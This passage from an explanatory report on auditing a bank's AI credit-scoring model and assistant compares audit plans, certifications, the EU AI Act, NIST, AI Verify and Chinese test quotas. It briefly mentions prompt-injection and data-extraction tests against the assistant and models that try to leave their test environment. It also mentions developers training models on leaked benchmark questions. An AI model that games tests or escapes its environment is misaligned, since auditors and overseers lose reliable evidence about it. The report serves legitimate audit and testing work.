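| 1 | R5: Hidden instructions | New test: 200 payslips from 100 templates | Queries | Attackers who adapt to failures |
| 1 | R5: Typed instructions | Rerun with new wording: 50 goals, 20 attempts each | Queries | Languages other than the bank's own |
| 1 | R1: Wrong labels | New test: 400 random loans against payment histories | Data | Loans still running |
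| 1 | R1: Missing groups | Recount: loan records against about 5,500 recent applicants | Data | People who never apply |
| 2 | R4: Disclosure in conversation | Rerun: 600 attempts to obtain an invented applicant's details | Queries | Very long conversations |
| 2 | R4: Recall of training data | Accept the bank's result after rescoring 100 answers | Queries, data | Training data the bank never saw |
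| 2 | R4: Leaks between customers | New test: details entered in 100 sessions, searched for in 100 others; interview with the supplier | Queries, supplier's staff | Conversations that the supplier stores |
| 3 | R2: Unequal approval | Recalculate from all decisions in 2026, about 22,000 | Data | Refused applicants who would have repaid |
| 3 | R2: Combined characteristics | New test on the same decisions | Data | Small groups |
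| 3 | R3: Changing mix of applicants | Recalculate the drift index; check calibration on loans from 2025 | Data | Most loans from 2026 |
| 4 | R6: Officers no longer checking | Review 150 past applications; interview eight officers | Logs, staff | Checks that leave no record |
| 4 | R6: Officers following wrong scores | User study: 24 officers, 40 invented applications each | Staff | Behaviour when nobody is watching |

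R5 comes first because it has the highest score. The labels have one of the lowest scores, but they also belong in week 1 because the week 3 calibration check would be meaningless if many of them were wrong. A security tester and a data analyst can do the two jobs at the same time. Weeks 5 and 6 are for repeating tests that went wrong, checking facts with the bank and writing the report.

The sample sizes follow from the precision the board needs. The 600 attempts to obtain personal data are just enough to support a "low" severity rating if none succeeds. If 12 of the 400 labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. The 150 past applications give a margin of error of at most 8 percentage points.

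Two of the samples are barely large enough. If women over 60 make up 5% of applicants, a year of decisions includes about 1,100 of them. That is enough to show that these women get loans less often but, as in the earlier example, not enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.75 from four-fifths.

In the user study, each group of 12 officers makes 120 decisions on wrongly scored applications. Decisions by the same officer resemble one another, and with a correlation of 0.1, the 120 decisions give about as much information as 63 independent ones. If 60% of the decisions were wrong with the scores and 25% without them, the interval for the difference would run from about 19 to 51 percentage points. That interval is wide, but it would be enough to show that officers follow wrong scores.

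If the bank allowed only queries, three of the twelve rows would remain, and the auditor could no longer say anything about the scoring model. The board might then decide the audit is not worth its price.

### What a buyer can get in late 2026

Instead of commissioning its own audit, the bank might ask its supplier for an existing certificate. The newest offering for AI agents combines two kinds of assurance. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced it on 19 October and call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

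One half is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant gives an opinion on an organisation's controls. According to Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, the opinion covers only the controls in scope during a specified period, and it is neither a certification nor a guarantee that no security problems exist. The criteria may change soon, as the AICPA is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

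The other half is certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, which requires tests of the AI itself. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests that outside parties must run at least every three months, for harmful answers (including offensive content, bias, deception and risky advice), answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, and other high-risk outputs defined in the risk taxonomy. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs adds that the standard requires a documented risk taxonomy, tests before deployment and adversarial tests by a third party. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also mentions safeguards against data leaks and tests for unauthorised tool calls.

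Quarterly tests suit a product whose supplier keeps changing the language model. But the taxonomy defines some of the high-risk outputs, so a risk missing from it may go untested. A buyer should ask for the taxonomy along with the certificate.

Companies have begun to advertise their certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that on 18 November the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it. Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence of how well the product did in the tests.

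Other firms certify how an organisation governs its AI. The accounting firm Aprio was accredited to do this in July, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026). For each document the supplier might present, the table shows what the bank would still have to examine.

| Document | What it covers | What the bank still has to examine |
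|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Selected controls over a set period | Whether the assistant resists attacks and gives correct answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and its safeguards | The agent with the bank's own instructions and permissions; the scoring model; the loan officers |
| AI governance certificate | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a particular system works |

An AIUC-1 certificate for the assistant would be useful evidence mainly for R4 and R5, two of the six example risks. The other four rows of the register would have no evidence.

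The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It put the potential at over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced numerous barriers. The roadmap set out immediate government actions to support them, but the Starmer government, which published it, left office in 2026, so a buyer should check which of its plans still apply.

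The largest new source of demand is probably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), developers of the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The Accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

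The companies, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI, agreed on dates in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
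| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

No date is set for the auditors to finish, and the companies may hire an auditor a month before they have the standards that the auditor would use as criteria. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work.

The auditor's task is unclear as well. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls work. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said in December that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off when a model tries to leave its test environment, but not test how often the model tries. A bank whose supplier is one of the six companies should ask whether the auditor tested the controls or the model's behavior.

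### Who qualifies as an auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, independent checks on the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body checks the auditor's competence and impartiality.

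Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Strict rules on qualifications would keep out some of its competitors, and the article praises the offering from the AICPA and AIUC. The gap in the Accord is real, but Schellman's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the remedy. Accreditation shows that a firm follows proper procedures, but the firm may still lack the skill to break a language model. Desai partly agrees, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both bring something necessary and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The article also warns that costly assurance could shut out smaller developers.

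There is no agreement on who should do the accrediting either. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, describes competing proposals. Some would have many private organisations certify models. Others would create a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside assessors within AI companies. Private certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. A single body would avoid that competition, but its mistakes would affect every model.

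The same article warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important mechanisms of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Qualified auditors would still face both problems.

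The bank can get some direct evidence of an auditor's skill by planting faults, as it does to check its own tests. Before the audit, its security team could plant five faults in a test copy of the system and tell the board about them, but not the auditor's testers. If the testers found four, the board would have some reason to trust them when they report no faults, though five faults are too few to estimate their skill precisely. If the testers found only one, the bank should ask for different testers, even if the original ones are accredited.

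## How standards bodies and regulators use such maps

Official documents on AI risk vary in how fully they match risks to tests. Some require an organisation to treat its risks but leave the choice of tests open. Others list risks with suggested actions, and a few name tests or types of test. Most omit the number of attempts and the threshold, so an auditor has to supply them.

### From risk treatment to named tests

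ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI in organisations, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and choose a treatment for each. It has a control on verification and validation but does not prescribe particular tests. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on managing AI risks and contains no requirements.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, a voluntary supplement to its risk framework, lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. Some of these actions are tests, such as red teaming a model to see whether it reveals personal information.

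The UK's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, suggests tests for each of 21 quality attributes. The table shows what one clause of each kind contributes to testing for disclosure of personal data (R4).

| Clause | What it contributes | What the auditor must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.3 on risk treatment | The bank must choose a treatment for the risk | Whether to test at all, and every detail of the test |
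| Generative AI Profile, action on privacy | Red-team the model for personal information and training data | The attacker's access and effort, a comparison group, the number of attempts, the limit |
| UK framework, security attribute | Run penetration tests on the programming interfaces and check for data leaks | The details to search for, the number of attempts, the limit |

The audit plan's entry for disclosure in conversation, with its 600 attempts, is more specific than any of these.

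The UK framework's sample thresholds need to be applied with care. One is that every group should make up at least 15% of the data. A group that makes up 3% of the bank's applicants would fall below this threshold even if the loan records represented applicants perfectly. The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", so the bank could replace the 15% threshold with a comparison of each group's share of the records and its share of applicants. The framework uses "testing" for checks of the whole system and "evaluation" for checks of the model, which differs from NIST's usage.

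The Australian government's *Statement 26* names several testing techniques, including combinatorial testing, which samples from combinations of inputs that are too numerous to test in full. For example, five fields with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen test cases can include every pair of values from different fields. The statement requires agencies to define how they decide whether a test case has passed, but only recommends that they trace test cases to risks, so an agency could meet the mandatory criteria without a risk-to-test map.

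Under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which the bank followed when it built its map, testers choose types of test based on the risks. Singapore's AI Verify comes with software that runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. For its other principles, such as accountability, users answer questions and supply documents. The software can calculate a fairness metric, but the bank still has to decide which metric fits its loans and what result is acceptable.

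### One row of the NIST and AI Verify crosswalk

A company that has used AI Verify may want to count the results towards NIST's framework. NIST (2023) published a crosswalk that links the 19 categories of its framework to clauses of AI Verify. The row for Measure 2, under which organisations evaluate AI systems for trustworthy characteristics, lists about 30 clauses spread over all 11 AI Verify principles, including six on fairness and four on robustness.

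If the bank runs AI Verify's fairness tests on its scoring model, the result is evidence for the part of Measure 2 on fairness and bias. It provides almost no evidence for the other 12 parts, which range from safety and privacy to environmental impact. The row does not show which clause belongs to which part. Even for fairness and bias, NIST asks only that the organisation evaluate fairness and document the results. A bank that documented a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 would meet that request whether or not the ratio was acceptable.

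The crosswalk also has no match types, so a reader can't tell a near-equivalent from a loose association. Fairness clause 7.2 appears in 10 of the 19 rows, including those on company policies, tracking risks over time and recovery plans. Evidence that satisfies this clause is unlikely to satisfy the requirements in all ten rows.

NIST has a similar crosswalk for the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It links the evaluation of fairness and bias to two controls on assessing a system's impact, one for individuals and groups and one for society. The crosswalk doesn't link that evaluation to the control on verification and validation. The bank could therefore complete both impact assessments without comparing approval rates.

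The links in these maps show that two documents cover the same subject, but not that a test for one would satisfy the other. An auditor who wants to reuse a result therefore has to read both linked clauses and compare the test with each.

### What the EU's AI Act requires in testing

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its requirements depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. If the bank operates in the EU, its scoring model will have to meet Articles 9 to 15. The assistant probably won't have to, as long as it does not help assess applicants.

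| Article | Requirement relevant to testing | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Test before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | Set the limit for unequal approval before calculating the rates |
| 10: Data | Examine the data for gaps and possible biases | Compare the loan records with current applicants |
| 11: Technical documentation | Keep test logs and signed, dated test reports | File each report with the version tested |
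| 12: Record-keeping | Log events automatically | Make later reviews of decisions possible |
| 13: Information for users | State the accuracy that tests have established | Tell loan officers how often the score is wrong, and for whom |
| 14: Human oversight | Let people understand, question and override outputs | Study whether officers notice wrong scores |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it | Repeat the accuracy tests after release |

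The Act goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires tests and a threshold, but gives no numbers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that these articles assume evaluators can break "accuracy" or "fairness" down into measurable criteria, but give them limited guidance on how to do it.

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article doesn't apply to the bank, though it may apply to the bank's supplier.

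The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate their models for four systemic risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. The Code lists suitable types of test, such as question sets, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories choose the tests and define which levels of risk they will accept. They normally also have to use independent outside evaluators. The earlier comparison of six public benchmarks with the Code showed that a signatory that relied only on popular benchmarks could leave whole capabilities untested.

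### Turning "appropriate" accuracy into a criterion

The EU intends to make its broad terms more precise through harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a system conforms to a listed standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but they lose this presumption.

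The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards in ten areas. Where applicable, they must contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The accuracy standards must require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, and to measure them reliably. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, and warns against confusing it with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric.

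The distinction matters for the bank because its model has lower statistical accuracy than a rule that approved everyone. To show that the model's accuracy is appropriate, the bank could instead report the share of defaulting borrowers the model identifies and the share of repaying borrowers it would wrongly refuse. The bank would then use the harm that errors cause to justify a required level for each, measure both on loans the developers never saw, and declare the results with their uncertainty. An auditor could check each step even though no standard had prescribed the levels.

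The standards will probably let providers choose many of their own accuracy metrics and thresholds. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may not be possible to prescribe these for every high-risk system. It says the standards should mainly set general requirements to ensure that a provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate". CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) takes the same approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Its chapter on testing covers test plans, tests under real-world conditions and reports.

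Each harmonised standard must include an annex that links its clauses to the articles of the Act. This annex is a stricter crosswalk than NIST's. If a standard covers a legal requirement only partly, the annex must list what is missing. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be listed as covering what that standard covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 can't replace these standards. The Commission found that its goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires. JRC explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If the bank focused on its own objectives, it might rate unequal approval by the fines and bad publicity it could bring, but the Act requires it to consider how a wrongful refusal affects the applicant.

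### Where the European rules stand in December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the extended deadline for the standards |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes an amendment that postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules apply, and enforcement of the applicable rules begins |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, takes effect |
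| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request for standards expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 to 15 apply to credit scoring and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | They also apply to high-risk AI in certain regulated products |

The amendment is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the missing standards were one reason for the delay. The delay leaves the bank about a year before its scoring model must comply. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

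EN 18286 covers quality management, as required by Article 17 of the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. A provider who conforms to it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for how it runs its organisation, but this presumption does not cover the accuracy, fairness or security of a system. If a supplier advertises conformity with "the EU's harmonised AI standard", that claim gives an auditor no evidence about any test.

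The standards that matter most for testing are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that standards on risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity were still being drafted. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives a starting date of 4 August 2026 for a separate draft on accuracy. By October, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code instead, but following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

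To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the consultation before it is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported, and the bank should expect to revise its tests when the second edition appears.

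Outsiders also have difficulty finding out who writes these criteria. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness. Companies can benefit from helping to choose the criteria by which others will judge them, a conflict of interest similar to the one in an audit.

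### Unfinished testing standards at ISO/IEC and NIST

International standards on testing are also incomplete. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards body still listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series as under development. Part 3 will cover verification and validation analysis, and part 8 will cover the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. Part 7, on red teaming, was still an early draft in August.

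Part 8 would be the most useful of these for the bank's assistant. Until ISO and IEC publish it, a supplier who claims to follow it should name the draft and its date, because a later draft may change the tests.

NIST's outline for a testing standard and its draft TEVV-Athlon framework are not standards, so a supplier can't claim to conform to them. NIST plans to give its preliminary text for the standard to a standards organisation, whose members could still change it. In the meantime, the bank can follow NIST's risk framework by measuring the most significant risks first and documenting those it will not or cannot measure. The empty rows on the bank's map record these unmeasured risks.

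### China's quotas of test questions

China has gone further in prescribing numbers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework pairs risks with technical and organisational measures. These are mostly safeguards, such as filtering training data, so they show what a developer should do about a risk but not how to test whether the safeguards worked.

Another TC260 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), ties risks directly to tests. It dates from February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since adopted its approach. Developers use it for the security assessment they carry out before offering a service to the public. It lists 31 risks in five classes:

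- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discriminatory content
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- content too unreliable for specialised uses such as medical information

The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two classes and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate refusal tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The assistant in the earlier example, which refused 98% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, would pass the first of these tests and fail the second.

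This is close to a complete map, with risks, tests, metrics and thresholds. But the pass rate is pooled across risks, so it can hide failure on a single risk. A risk with 20 of the 2,000 questions would contribute about ten to a random sample of 1,000. If the model answered all ten unacceptably and everything else well, it would still score 99%. Developers also write their own questions, so two models that both score 95% may have taken tests of very different difficulty. And because the tests cover only generated content, they would give the bank no evidence about its scoring model, even though discrimination is one of the five classes.

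Some of the risks also reflect political aims. The first class includes content the government regards as a threat to its rule, so a good result partly measures censorship. A bank elsewhere could adopt the quotas and the paired refusal tests without adopting the list of risks.

### Fixed test lists or a free choice

The strongest practical reason to prescribe tests is that it makes results comparable. If one bank allows 5% of creditworthy applicants to be refused and another allows 8%, both may be able to justify their limits, and an applicant learns little from reading that both "met their accuracy criteria". Because New York's law on hiring tools set a shared metric, researchers could compare 116 audits and find impossible values in more than half.

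Fixed tests also provide legal certainty, because a provider knows in advance what it has to do. A small company can avoid paying experts to design and defend a method. Fixed tests make it harder for providers to choose a favourable test.

The same score can mean different things in different settings. Suppose a regulator required 95% accuracy from every loan-scoring model. A lender could meet this by approving everyone if 99% of its borrowers repay. But if only 80% repay, a model that is right about 90% of loans would be useful and still break the rule. The regulator could prescribe a better metric, but it would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for small overdrafts and how many for mortgages.

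Fixed tests also become outdated. The Commission first requested its standards in May 2023, and three and a half years later most are still drafts. Tests written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have covered an assistant that edits loan applications. Once developers know the exact questions, they can also train a model to answer them, as the leaked benchmarks show. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem, but a provider that fails then can't easily check whether the test was fair.

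Prescribing only evidence, rather than results, avoids some of these difficulties, but a provider can then satisfy a check with a report showing that its system failed. For example, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page turns the article into yes-or-no checks, one of which is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. Such a list helps an auditor find missing documents, but someone still has to read the reports to find out how the system performed.

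The case for fixed rules is strongest for the procedure and the metric, and weakest for the test items and the limit. A regulator could require every lender to set its limit before testing, test on cases the developers have not seen, and report results by group with their uncertainty. These rules would work as well for a model from 2023 as for one from 2026. The regulator could also prescribe one or two common metrics, so that outsiders can compare lenders, and have an independent body keep and renew a small set of secret questions for assistants. Each lender would still choose further tests for its own risks and justify its limits.

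The EU's draft on risk management similarly lets providers set the limits. Common metrics for lending would need a more specific standard, and the Commission's request permits standards for particular sectors. Until one exists for credit, the bank can make its results easier to compare by publishing its selection-rate ratios and error rates with the formulas it used, even where the law lets it choose its own.
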